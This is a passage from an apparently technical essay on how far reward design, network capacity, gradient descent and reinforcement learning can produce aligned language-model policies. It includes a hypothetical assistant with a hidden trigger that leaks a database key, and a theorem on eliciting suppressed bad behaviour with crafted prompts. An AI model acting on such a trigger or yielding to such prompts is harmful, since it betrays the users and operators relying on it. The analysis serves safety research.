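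Skalse and Abate identify three classes of task whose rankings a single Markov reward mostly can't express. The first is tasks with several objectives, which a single reward can combine only as a weighted sum. If a developer wants the most helpful policy among those whose safety score is at least $c$, no weighting gives the right ranking except in a few degenerate cases. The second is tasks that involve risk, where someone might reasonably prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no Markov reward reproduces the standard mathematical models of this preference across all possible trajectories.

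The third class, called modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do, as in the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start". For any one known environment, a Markov reward can give the right ranking, but the designer would have to list every state from which return is possible. Outside trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment. Specialised algorithms exist for tasks in all three classes, so the limitation applies to single Markov rewards, not to reinforcement learning in general.

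*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) states that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if they satisfy the four axioms of expected-utility theory and a fifth axiom about how delay affects preferences. One of the four, continuity, rules out giving one good absolute priority over another. A Markov reward therefore cannot represent the preferences of a designer who would accept no increase in the risk of a death for any amount of convenience. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that rewards cannot encode goals that involve incomparable or incommensurable values.

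A more expressive objective can be harder to train on. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways to state an objective, pair by pair, in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, and found none that is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. For example, a formula in linear temporal logic, such as "the system never reveals the key", is true or false of a whole trajectory, and policies are ranked by the probability that it is true. Markov rewards can't reproduce every such ranking, because the value of a policy under a Markov reward changes only gradually as the policy changes.

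Suppose an assistant reveals the key with probability $p$ at each message and runs forever. It will eventually reveal the key if $p$ is even one in a billion, so the probability that it never does is 1 at $p = 0$ and 0 everywhere else. Using that probability as the objective matches the specification exactly but gives gradient descent no slope to follow, because reducing $p$ from a half to one in a billion doesn't change it. A developer can instead penalise each leak, which gives a slope, but then a small $p$ incurs almost no penalty.

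### What a network of fixed size can compute

However good the training signal is, training can produce a policy only if some setting of the network's parameters computes it. A parameter stored in 16 bits can take at most $2^{16}$ values, so a network with $P$ such parameters has at most $2^{16P}$ settings and can compute at most that many policies. If messages can be any length, there are infinitely many policies that answer each message yes or no, and the network can represent only finitely many of them.

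There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and $2^{2^n}$ yes-or-no rules for them. With $n = 44$, which is less than six characters of ordinary text, the exponent $2^n$ is about 17.6 trillion. A network with a trillion parameters can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the yes-or-no rules, even for strings this short.

This counting argument rules out coverage for any specification that leaves many answers free, such as "never reveal the key". It doesn't show which policies the network cannot represent, and they may be ones that nobody could describe or would want. The network can still represent the assistant that answers everything with a blank line. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, cite a classical result that if a program computes a yes-or-no rule in $T$ steps, a network of size at most proportional to $T^2$ can represent it. So if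 an aligned and useful policy has a reasonably fast program, a large enough network can represent it.

Universal approximation theorems, which mathematicians began to prove for neural networks in the late 1980s, make a similar promise for continuous functions. Take any continuous function $g$ on a closed and bounded region $K$, and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero. Some network $N$ with a single hidden layer then satisfies

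$$\max_{x \in K} |N(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon.$$

This holds for any continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial, including ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The error bound covers every input in the region, as a worst-case specification requires.

But the required size depends on the function, the region and the tolerance. The graph of a network with one input and neurons of the kind just mentioned is made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per neuron. To approximate $x^2$ between 0 and 1 to within 0.0001, 50 equal pieces are enough. Between 0 and 100, the same accuracy with pieces of the same length takes 5,000. No finite number of pieces is enough for every $x$, because the last piece continues in a straight line while $x^2$ curves away from it. The theorems therefore give no guarantee about inputs outside the chosen region, and they don't show that training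 will find the network.

The remaining error also matters when the specification has a sharp boundary. If a bank must refuse every application with a risk score above 50, a network that approximates the score to within 0.1 can approve one at 50.05. Refusing every application the network scores above 49.9 would prevent this, but the bank would also refuse a few applications that score 50 or below. The specification permits those extra refusals, but it would not if it also required the bank to approve every score up to 50.

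Transformers are further limited by their fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the input. In a single pass, a transformer whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length can compute only functions in the complexity class TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. TC⁰ includes addition and multiplication, but most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that it excludes tracking the order of five cups through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles.

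A transformer can get around this limit by writing down intermediate steps. If it records the order of the cups after every shuffle and reads its own notes, each step needs only a simple calculation. If the number of intermediate tokens can grow polynomially with input length, transformers can perform any polynomial-time computation. These limits concern inputs that grow without bound, and a deep enough transformer can handle 100 shuffles in one pass. But if a specification requires an immediate answer for any number of shuffles, a given transformer probably cannot represent any aligned policy, though the same architecture may be able to if the specification allows written working.

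### Why gradient descent fails on parity

Parity is the standard example of a target that a network can represent but training fails to find. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones in a fixed, hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. There are $2^d$ possible subsets, each defining a different target.

In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on this parity task. Each network had one hidden layer of $10d$ neurons, which is enough to represent every parity. The task became harder as $d$ increased, and around $d = 30$ the networks still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

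The explanation is that the gradient is almost the same for every target. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that uses the wrong subset is no better than a coin flip. This is true even if the guess includes 14 of 15 relevant positions. Let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output with parameters $w$, and let $h(x)$ be the correct label, coded as +1 or −1. With a squared loss, the gradient is

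$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how strongly the label is correlated with the network's sensitivity to each parameter. Since the parities are uncorrelated with one another, a network can't be sensitive in a way that correlates with many of them at once. The squared sizes of the second term, added up over all $2^d$ targets, come to at most $G^2$, where $G$ bounds the average size of $\nabla p_w(x)$. Averaging over the targets gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues for parities:

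$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

The left side is the variance of the gradient across the possible targets at any one setting of the parameters. For $d = 30$, the denominator is 1,073,741,824, and its square root is 32,768, so the gradient for one hidden subset typically differs from the average over all subsets by at most $G/32{,}768$. A gradient estimated from a batch of examples has random error of roughly $G$ divided by the square root of the batch size. Each batch would need about a billion examples for this error to be as small as that difference. With $d = 100$, it would need about $10^{30}$.

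The data contain enough information to identify the subset, so the failure comes from the search method. Each example gives one equation about which of the 30 positions are relevant, and solving the equations from 40 random examples almost always identifies all the relevant ones. The bound holds for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network doesn't help, although $G$ depends on the network.

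The theorem assumes that the target is drawn at random from a large family of uncorrelated functions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that a parity is not hard to learn when the developer knows the relevant positions in advance. For example, a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits. The proof that training fails also assumes that the gradients contain an error, though one far smaller than a computer's rounding error.

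### How a different recipe makes parity learnable

Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity if the developer can design the starting network. The same holds for any family of functions that some algorithm can learn in polynomial time from polynomially many examples. For each such family, there is a network of polynomial size, with starting weights that the developer can compute in polynomial time, from which gradient descent on one example at a time learns the family almost as accurately as the algorithm does. The starting weights don't depend on which function in the family is the target.

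The starting network works like a small computer, with weights arranged so that the training updates carry out the other learning algorithm, which for parity could be the one that solves equations. Abbe and Sandon remark that there may be no obvious practical reason to train a network this way. But they point out that to prove deep learning can't learn something another efficient method can, one has to restrict the training recipe, for instance by requiring random starting weights.

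The batch size is one such limit. For gradient descent with a little noise of size $\sigma$ and batches of $m$ examples, Abbe and Sandon give the bound

$$\text{error} \ge \frac{1}{2} - \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{m} + C\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $J$ is the total size of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels, and $C$ is the cross-predictability, which measures how well a random function from the family predicts another. For random parities of 30 bits, $C$ is $2^{-30}$. If $J/\sigma$ is 10 and the batch size is practically unlimited, the network gets at least 44% of answers wrong. With one example per batch instead, the right side is negative, so the bound does not limit the network's accuracy.

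The bound also shows why small parities are manageable. If the developer knows that three of the 30 positions are relevant, there are only 4,060 possible targets, and $C$ is about 1/4,060. If 15 are relevant, there are about 155 million targets. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy full-batch gradient descent can efficiently learn parities of $k$ positions only if $k$ stays constant as the strings get longer. By the same theory, if no starting network lets this method learn a random parity, then a network with random starting weights can't learn a typical fixed parity either, because random weights treat all positions alike.

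A developer can also keep an ordinary starting network and change the labels. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) analyse a one-layer transformer that learns the parity of $k$ relevant bits. They prove that gradient-based training with finite precision takes many steps if only the final answer has a label. A single gradient update is enough if the loss also includes the parities at intermediate stages and the transformer receives the correct earlier stages as it learns each new one (teacher forcing).

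Intermediate labels help because they divide one hard search into easy ones. If each stage combines two bits or earlier results, the learner only has to find the right pair. Thirty bits form 435 pairs, few enough that the gradient keeps a useful amount of signal. Kim and Suzuki also show that the transformer can learn without teacher forcing if it can use extra data to check its own intermediate steps.

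Experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained networks to predict the parity of the slopes in tuples of $k$ small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. One network trained only on the parity, and another also trained on the slope in each image. The first network fell further behind as $k$ grew, until it made no visible progress, even though it trained for 20,000 steps and the second for only 2,500.

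The developer needs extra knowledge to provide this help. Someone who supplies the intermediate parities must already know which positions are relevant, which is what the learner was supposed to find out. With the images, the developer only needed to recognise the slope of a line and know that slope mattered. Whether intermediate supervision is realistic depends on which case a task resembles. Rewards for individual reasoning steps raise the same issue in reinforcement learning.

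Whether gradient descent can learn a hidden parity of 30 bits depends on the training setup. It cannot practically do so from random weights with labels only for the final output, but it can if the initial weights are engineered or the intermediate stages are also labeled.

### Whether aligned policies resemble parity

If aligned policies were like parities, ordinary training would do no better than chance. The best argument that they are alike concerns policies with rare exceptions triggered by an exact condition. Suppose an assistant reveals the database key when a message contains one particular 30-bit code, its trigger, and behaves well otherwise. A random 30-bit string matches the trigger about once in a billion times, and two assistants with different triggers respond differently to only two strings. Training on random strings therefore provides almost no signal about which trigger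 an assistant has, much as it provides almost none about which positions matter in a parity.

However, a developer notices at once when a network has failed to learn a parity, because it is wrong half the time. An assistant with a trigger is right almost all the time, so the developer can't detect the trigger from its average performance. The policy of never revealing the key is itself very simple. The difficulty is in finding or removing an unknown exception to it, and the parity theorem doesn't show that training can't produce an assistant without one.

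A specification with a parity-like rule would be a closer match. For example, a system might be allowed to release medical records only when a request carries a valid authentication code. Cryptographers design such codes so that nobody can work out the rule from examples, and there is little reason to expect gradient descent to. A sensible developer would have ordinary software check the code and let the network handle the rest.

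Most norms that people care about don't depend on whether a count is odd or even. Suppose an assistant should refuse a request when at least three of five warning signs are present, and each sign is present half the time, independently of the others. An assistant that looks at only one sign is right 69% of the time. Looking at more signs raises this further, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. If the rule were to refuse when an odd number of signs is present, an assistant that looked at one sign, or even four, would be right only 50% of the time.

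Two premises of the hardness result are also doubtful for ordinary norms. The theorem concerns a random target from a huge family whose members have nothing in common, but rules about honesty, secrecy and harm overlap a great deal. It also concerns learning a single function, but a specification usually accepts many policies. Moreover, developers start from a base model rather than random weights. Human text contains many examples of people keeping secrets, turning down requests and explaining why something is wrong, so the base model has probably learned features that correlate with these norms before anyone trains it to follow them.

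These reasons suggest that ordinary norms are learnable on average, but they don't prove it. They also don't apply to worst-case conditions, because partial credit disappears as failures become rare. A developer who knows which messages cause failures can restore the training signal by training on more of them, as the factory did with a single example of the pressed emergency stop. But a developer worried about an unknown trigger doesn't know which example to add.

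## What reinforcement learning can reach from a pretrained model

A base model can respond to most messages in many ways, some good and some bad, and reinforcement learning shifts probability among those responses. The aligned policies a developer can get by scoring outputs alone depend on how far reinforcement learning can go beyond those responses.

### Why RL reinforces only what the model samples

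Most RL on language models is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from responses it has just generated. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used method of this kind. The model draws a group of responses to one prompt, say eight, and a checker gives each a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage. Leaving out some refinements, the parameters then move in the direction

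$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_G$ are the sampled responses and $A_i$ are their advantages. This makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less so.

If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.65 and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the rewards don't change the parameters. The sum has no term for a response the model didn't draw, however good it would have been.

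In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, made 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems and never solved 147 of them. During training with groups of eight attempts per problem, most of these 147 problems continued to give no useful gradient.

RL can make a response more probable even if the model never samples it, because the same parameters produce all responses. For example, training on easy problems may teach a step that harder problems also need. The argument that RL is limited to responses the model samples therefore strictly applies only to the direct effect of a reward, and much of the disagreement about RL is about how large the indirect effects are.

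### The best policy and the one training finds

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. RL then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

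The best policy has a simple formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Its probabilities are the starting probabilities times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to add up to 1.

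A response with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, but a rare response can become dominant. Suppose a behaviour has a starting probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the optimal policy shows the behaviour about 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the multiplier is about 485 million, and the policy shows the behaviour about 99.8% of the time. The probability reaches 50% near $\beta = 0.072$.

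The formula doesn't provide a way to find this policy. A model that shows the behaviour at a rate of one in a million needs a million samples on average to get its first reward, and a run with 100,000 samples on this prompt has less than a 10% chance of producing any reward. Training will therefore probably return a policy that almost never shows the behaviour, even though the optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ shows it almost every time.

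Reinforcement learning can be slow to reach a rare behaviour even when the developer computes the exact gradient of the expected reward instead of estimating it from samples. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is the log-odds of the behaviour. The gradient is then $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the behaviour's current probability. If $p$ starts at about a millionth, so does the gradient, and plain gradient ascent with a step size of 1 and no penalty takes about 500,000 steps to double $p$.

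### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves how much training RL needs, depending on the base model, in a simplified setting. Each response consists of $N$ tokens, each chosen from $k$ possibilities, and every prompt has exactly one correct response. A fixed rule turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers, called features. Training adjusts only a final layer, which scores each possible next token by a weighted sum of the features.

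They also assume that some setting of the weights gives the correct next token a score at least $\gamma$ higher than any other token's at every position, provided all the earlier tokens are correct. The weights and features have limited size, since otherwise scaling them up would enlarge this margin. The network can therefore represent the target, so training can fail only by not finding suitable weights.

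The reward is 1 if the whole response is correct and 0 otherwise. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least $\alpha$, a version of policy-gradient training raises that probability to $1 - \varepsilon$ on average after checking roughly

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

responses, ignoring logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ is the expected wait for a first success. Moving from a base probability of one in a thousand to one in a million makes that part of the cost a thousand times larger.

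In the paper's terms, a prompt is off the base model's support if the model does hardly better on it than uniform guessing. With $k$ possible tokens and a response of length $N$, guessing succeeds with probability $k^{-N}$, so the expected number of attempts is $k^N$, which grows exponentially with the length of the response. For $k = 32$ and $N = 128$, that number has 193 digits.

To bring the error over all prompts below 5%, training must succeed on nearly all prompts outside the hardest 5%. The amount of training needed therefore depends on the base model's probability of success near the fifth percentile of prompts, which Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call the likelihood quantile. They prove that in the worst case no algorithm that learns only from checking complete responses can avoid this dependence. A better pretraining method can't remove it in general either. Any method can leave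 the model no better than guessing on the hard prompts if there are too few labelled examples, but with substantially more, ordinary supervised training already achieves the low error that RL was meant to provide.

Process rewards, which score a response while the model is still writing it, can make the search much shorter. If a checker confirms each token, the model can try possibilities for the first position until one passes, keep it, and move on to the next. The search then takes on the order of $Nk$ checks instead of $k^N$, or 4,096 instead of a 193-digit number. The base model needs a reasonable chance only of continuing a correct beginning, not of producing the whole response. Intermediate labels made parity learnable for the same reason.

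Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested outcome and process rewards on synthetic data with 32 clusters of prompts and responses of 128 tokens. After pretraining, the correct response had a probability below $10^{-12}$ on four of the clusters. Training with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps of 1,024 samples left that probability near zero on all four, while process rewards raised the average across them. They also compared Qwen3-8B with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 attempts at each. The post-trained model did better on most of the range, but each model never solved some of the problems. Sixty-four attempts are too few to tell whether the chance of success on those problems is one in a thousand or practically zero.

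Real training differs from this setting in ways that could weaken the barrier. RL usually changes the whole network, so success on some prompts can improve the features the model uses on others. The lower bounds hold for the worst case, and actual tasks may be easier. The theory also assumes that process rewards are perfectly accurate and noise-free, which real ones are not.

The assumption of a single correct response matters most for alignment, because most specifications accept many responses. The relevant probability is the total over all acceptable responses. If a refusal can take a million forms and each has a probability of one in a billion, the base model refuses once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough for training to work with. If the developer insisted on one particular wording, the probability would be only one in a billion. The barrier is therefore a much stronger objection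 to coverage than to existence.

### When outcome rewards teach the right steps

Outcome rewards can sometimes guide a model through intermediate steps without a checker for each one. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, model a language model as choosing one of several fixed skills at each step of its reasoning. For a given skill and step, they define the task-advantage ratio as

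$$\frac{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{the model uses the skill})}{\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{it doesn't})}.$$

Training on successful responses makes the skill more probable at that step if the ratio is above 1 and less probable if it is below 1. When the correct skill has a clear enough advantage at every step, the model provably learns the whole sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. That count excludes failed samples, because the procedure redraws responses until one succeeds, so it is consistent with the $1/\alpha$ sampling requirement.

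With a poor base model, RL can start by discouraging the right first step. Suppose that step succeeds only if the right second step follows, and the base model takes that second step 1% of the time. Every other first step is a shortcut that passes the checker 5% of the time. The right first step then succeeds only 0.2 times as often as the others (0.01/0.05), so RL initially makes it less likely, even though the two right steps together always succeed. Barzilai and colleagues prove that training can settle on an inferior sequence in this way even though the model can represent the right one.

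### Whether RL adds abilities

In 2025 researchers began to dispute this for real language models. Both sides use pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1024 of about 64%. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, it should raise pass@1 a lot and pass@k for large $k$ very little.

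In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), the RL-trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the advantage often disappeared when both had many attempts. By contrast, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that prolonged RL makes some problems solvable that the base model fails even under extensive sampling. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions separately, but not their combination, and found that RL could teach the combination.

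Such comparisons are hard to interpret with ordinary models, because nobody knows exactly what was in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar. One rule lets the model replace "dff" with "b". The pretraining data contained only chains of steps that each applied a single rule. In RL the model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, and it was rewarded only for a well-formed solution that ended in the right symbol. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took more than 256 tokens.

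Given 1,024 attempts at each of 80 held-out problems, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the problems and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems from those groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rules into one valid step, for example replacing "bae" directly with "a". These merged steps became more common after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500.

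The hardest problems in RL training were easier than the ones in those two groups. The model found shortcuts on problems where it could already earn some rewards, then applied them to problems where it had earned none. The sampling argument does not rule out this indirect effect. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying Boolean circuits.

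The same study compared RL with fine-tuning on the model's own successful responses. The fine-tuned model improved faster at first and then levelled off. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce everything in a successful response, including invalid steps that didn't prevent success. GRPO also uses failed responses, so a step becomes less likely if it is more common in failed responses than in successful ones.

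In Qu's experiment, three small models learned to do each of two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly: moving the first digit to the end, and adding 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. But none produced a correct combination of the two on 150 held-out problems with 64 attempts each. Qu then trained some versions on 100 or 300 worked combinations before giving all versions the same 150 RL updates.

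| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Also 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Also 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The table gives accuracy on a single attempt before and after RL. The after-RL figures are averages over three runs. In the first row, only Gemma improved, because before RL it had solved six of the 2,000 training prompts at least once in 64 attempts, according to its training logs. The two Qwen models remained at zero until they had seen some combinations.

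RL can also reduce the range of solutions a model finds. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution to a Countdown puzzle. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an RL method, and drew 320 responses per puzzle at each checkpoint. At step 50, the model was right on 5.1% of single attempts and found 33.7% of the possible solutions. By step 275, its accuracy had risen to 28.5%, but it found only 11.1% of the solutions, and its pass@256 had fallen from 59.6% to 38.5%.

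The apparent effect of RL depends on the starting point used for comparison. The untrained base model found 9.7% of the solutions and had a pass@256 of 22.8%, and RL increased both over the whole run. It broadened the model's range early on and then narrowed it. Part of the early gain probably came from formatting, because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports both broadening and narrowing on mathematics benchmarks. During RL, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it later lost some of these, and it also lost others that the base model had solved.

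Other reports of new abilities rest on weaker evidence. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,795 mathematics examples on which a model had failed all of its first eight attempts. The model solved about 65% of them at least once during training, which rewarded agreement among its own answers and used no answer key. But a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time, and it would then have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in another 80 attempts without any learning. The result shows that early failure needn't be permanent, but not that RL created the ability to succeed.

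Choosing problems because a model solved them can also exaggerate its gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) examines eight problems that a base model and an RL-trained model each failed to solve in 16 attempts, but that another variant solved at least once. That variant's accuracy on these problems was 9.4% in the original sample and 3.6% in a sample of 256 attempts per problem. The paper therefore does not count them as evidence of new ability.

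### Effective support

Qu proposes to settle much of the dispute by asking whether correct responses are in the model's effective support, the set of responses common enough to turn up within a feasible training budget. This set depends on the number of samples, the sampling settings and the training prompts. The mathematical support doesn't help predict what reinforcement learning can reach, because a language model gives almost every response some probability above zero.

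One would expect Yue and colleagues' result where effective support is already good, because RL turns occasional successes into frequent ones and the base model can reach the same successes with many attempts. Where complete solutions are very rare but not absent, RL can raise accuracy at both small and large $k$, as it did for the Qwen models after 100 combinations. Without any successes to reinforce, RL achieves nothing. Effective support can also grow during training, as in the grammar experiment, because shortcuts learned on easier problems bring harder ones within reach. So RL can find solutions that the base model practically never produces, and this does not contradict the argument about sampling.

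The idea is less useful for predicting results. Before RL, Gemma and the two Qwen models all had no successes on the held-out problems, and Qu found Gemma's rare successes on the training prompts only by looking back. Anyone can explain a success afterwards by assuming there was some support. To predict the result, a developer has to sample on the training prompts, with enough attempts to match the planned budget, and even then may miss what the model will learn from its easier successes.

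A developer can create support where the pretrained model lacks it. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) starts from 98 mathematics problems on which a model had no successes and adds one easier subproblem for each, generated with help from stronger models. The model then solved 78 of the original problems at least once, and its average accuracy on all 98 rose from zero to 46.9%. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* finds that a teacher's guidance can make problems that provided no gradient useful for training. Training with such help can reach policies that RL alone would miss from the same base model.

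### Desired conduct that the base model never shows

All these experiments used mathematics problems, puzzles or artificial tasks whose answers a program can check. None tested whether RL can teach a model to be honest, keep a secret or refuse a harmful request. The mechanism should also apply to these behaviors, since an update works the same way whatever the reward measures, but the numerical results may differ.

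Suppose a company wants its website assistant to decline any request for the database key and file a security report in a fixed format. The base model declines one time in five and never files a report. If the model earns a reward only for doing both, RL has nothing to reinforce. The company can first fine-tune the model on written demonstrations, or it can give a partial reward for declining and a larger one for also filing the report.

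Demonstrations need to make the behaviour frequent enough to sample, and RL can then make it reliable. Qu's results suggest that a modest number of demonstrations can be enough in a simple task, though the number needed will vary. Partial rewards carry a different risk, because they change what training favours. If declining alone earns most of the reward, the assistant may learn to decline and do nothing more. Both remedies also require someone who can produce the right conduct or recognise a step towards it, which is easy for declining a request but may not be for judging a long technical plan.

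Reinforcement learning can probably reach many everyday norms without much difficulty, because they already appear in the human text the base model was trained on. If a specification accepts any wording, only the combined probability of all acceptable responses has to be high enough for some to appear during training. The developer can estimate this probability by sampling. If none of 1,000 responses is acceptable, the true rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could still be 0.1%, which would give an average of one success per 1,000 attempts.

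### Undesired conduct that training makes rare

The same formulas apply to behaviour that a developer wants to remove. Suppose the assistant reveals the key in 1% of its responses to some message, and each leak earns a reward of −1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy divides the odds of a leak by about 22,000, which cuts the rate to about one in 2.2 million. A larger penalty would lower the rate further, but never to zero.

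Training may not get that far, because RL can penalize only the leaks it samples. In a run with 80,000 responses, a leak rate of 1% would produce about 800 examples to learn from. A rate of one in a million would most likely produce none. However, learning from the early leaks may also suppress the rarer ones.

One leak in a million may be good enough for an average-case specification but not for a worst-case one, because a behaviour that is rare after ordinary messages can be common after a message that someone has designed to bring it out. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem about this. They treat the model's output as a mixture,

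$$P = w\,P_- + (1 - w)\,P_+,$$

in which $P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and the weight $w$ of the bad component may be tiny but not zero. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The bad component's average score must stay at or below some negative level after every prompt. And the two components must remain distinguishable: in text drawn from the bad component, each further sentence must on average be better evidence for it than for the good one, by more than a fixed amount $D$ on a logarithmic scale. Under these assumptions, some prompt always brings the whole model's average score to within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of that negative level, or below it. A prompt of about

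$$\frac{1}{D}\left(\log\frac{1}{w} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences is long enough.

The prompt is evidence about which component is generating the text, so a prompt typical of $P_-$ raises the odds that the continuation will also come from $P_-$. With $D = 5$, each such sentence multiplies these odds by about 148, so three sentences can turn odds of one in a million into about 3 to 1 in favour of the bad component.

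Making the bad component rarer helps little because the length depends on the logarithm of $w$. With $D = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the length is about 3.5 sentences for a weight of one in a million and about 4.9 for one in a billion. Picking the best of several responses with a perfect scorer adds only the logarithm of the number of responses to the formula's sum.

The theorem shows that if a persistently bad and distinguishable component remains after training, a long enough prompt can make the model behave badly, however small the component's positive weight. It leaves open whether training can remove every such component and produce an aligned policy. Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the worse part need not stay bad after every prompt, and a model that responds well to everything has no component that meets the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also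 applies only to the model itself, so a limit on prompt length or a separate program that blocks the key could still protect the whole system.

It is uncertain how well the mixture describes real models. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract a bad component from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of the model to behave badly and used the copy's text to prompt the original. The original was Llama 2 13B chat, an open model released in 2023 and trained with RL from human feedback. It began to behave badly after a few sentences, about as many as they had predicted. They tested two behaviours, labelled "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration" in their source data.

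Zhou and Li observed something comparable in the number puzzle Countdown, where their trained model rarely began certain solutions and completed them in only 1.8% of attempts on its own. When they supplied just an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate rose to 21.2%. RL had made these solutions rare without removing the model's ability to carry them out. These results don't establish whether suppressed harmful conduct works the same way.

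Wolf and colleagues also estimated $D$ to be about five times larger for the chat model than for its pretrained version. They conjecture that RL from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to bring out with the right prompt. In their formula, the second effect can outweigh the first. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $D = 1$, a prompt of about 10.6 sentences is enough to bring out a component with a weight of one in a thousand. If training cut that weight to one in a billion and raised $D$ to 5, about 4.9 sentences would be enough.

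## Which of the fitting policies training selects

A policy that earns full reward in training may still not be aligned. Six policies fitted the factory's data for a normal week, but only one of them obeyed the emergency stop.

A large network can fit its training data with many different policies. Which one a developer gets depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a training procedure return one policy rather than another that fits the data equally well.

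### Goals that earn the same reward

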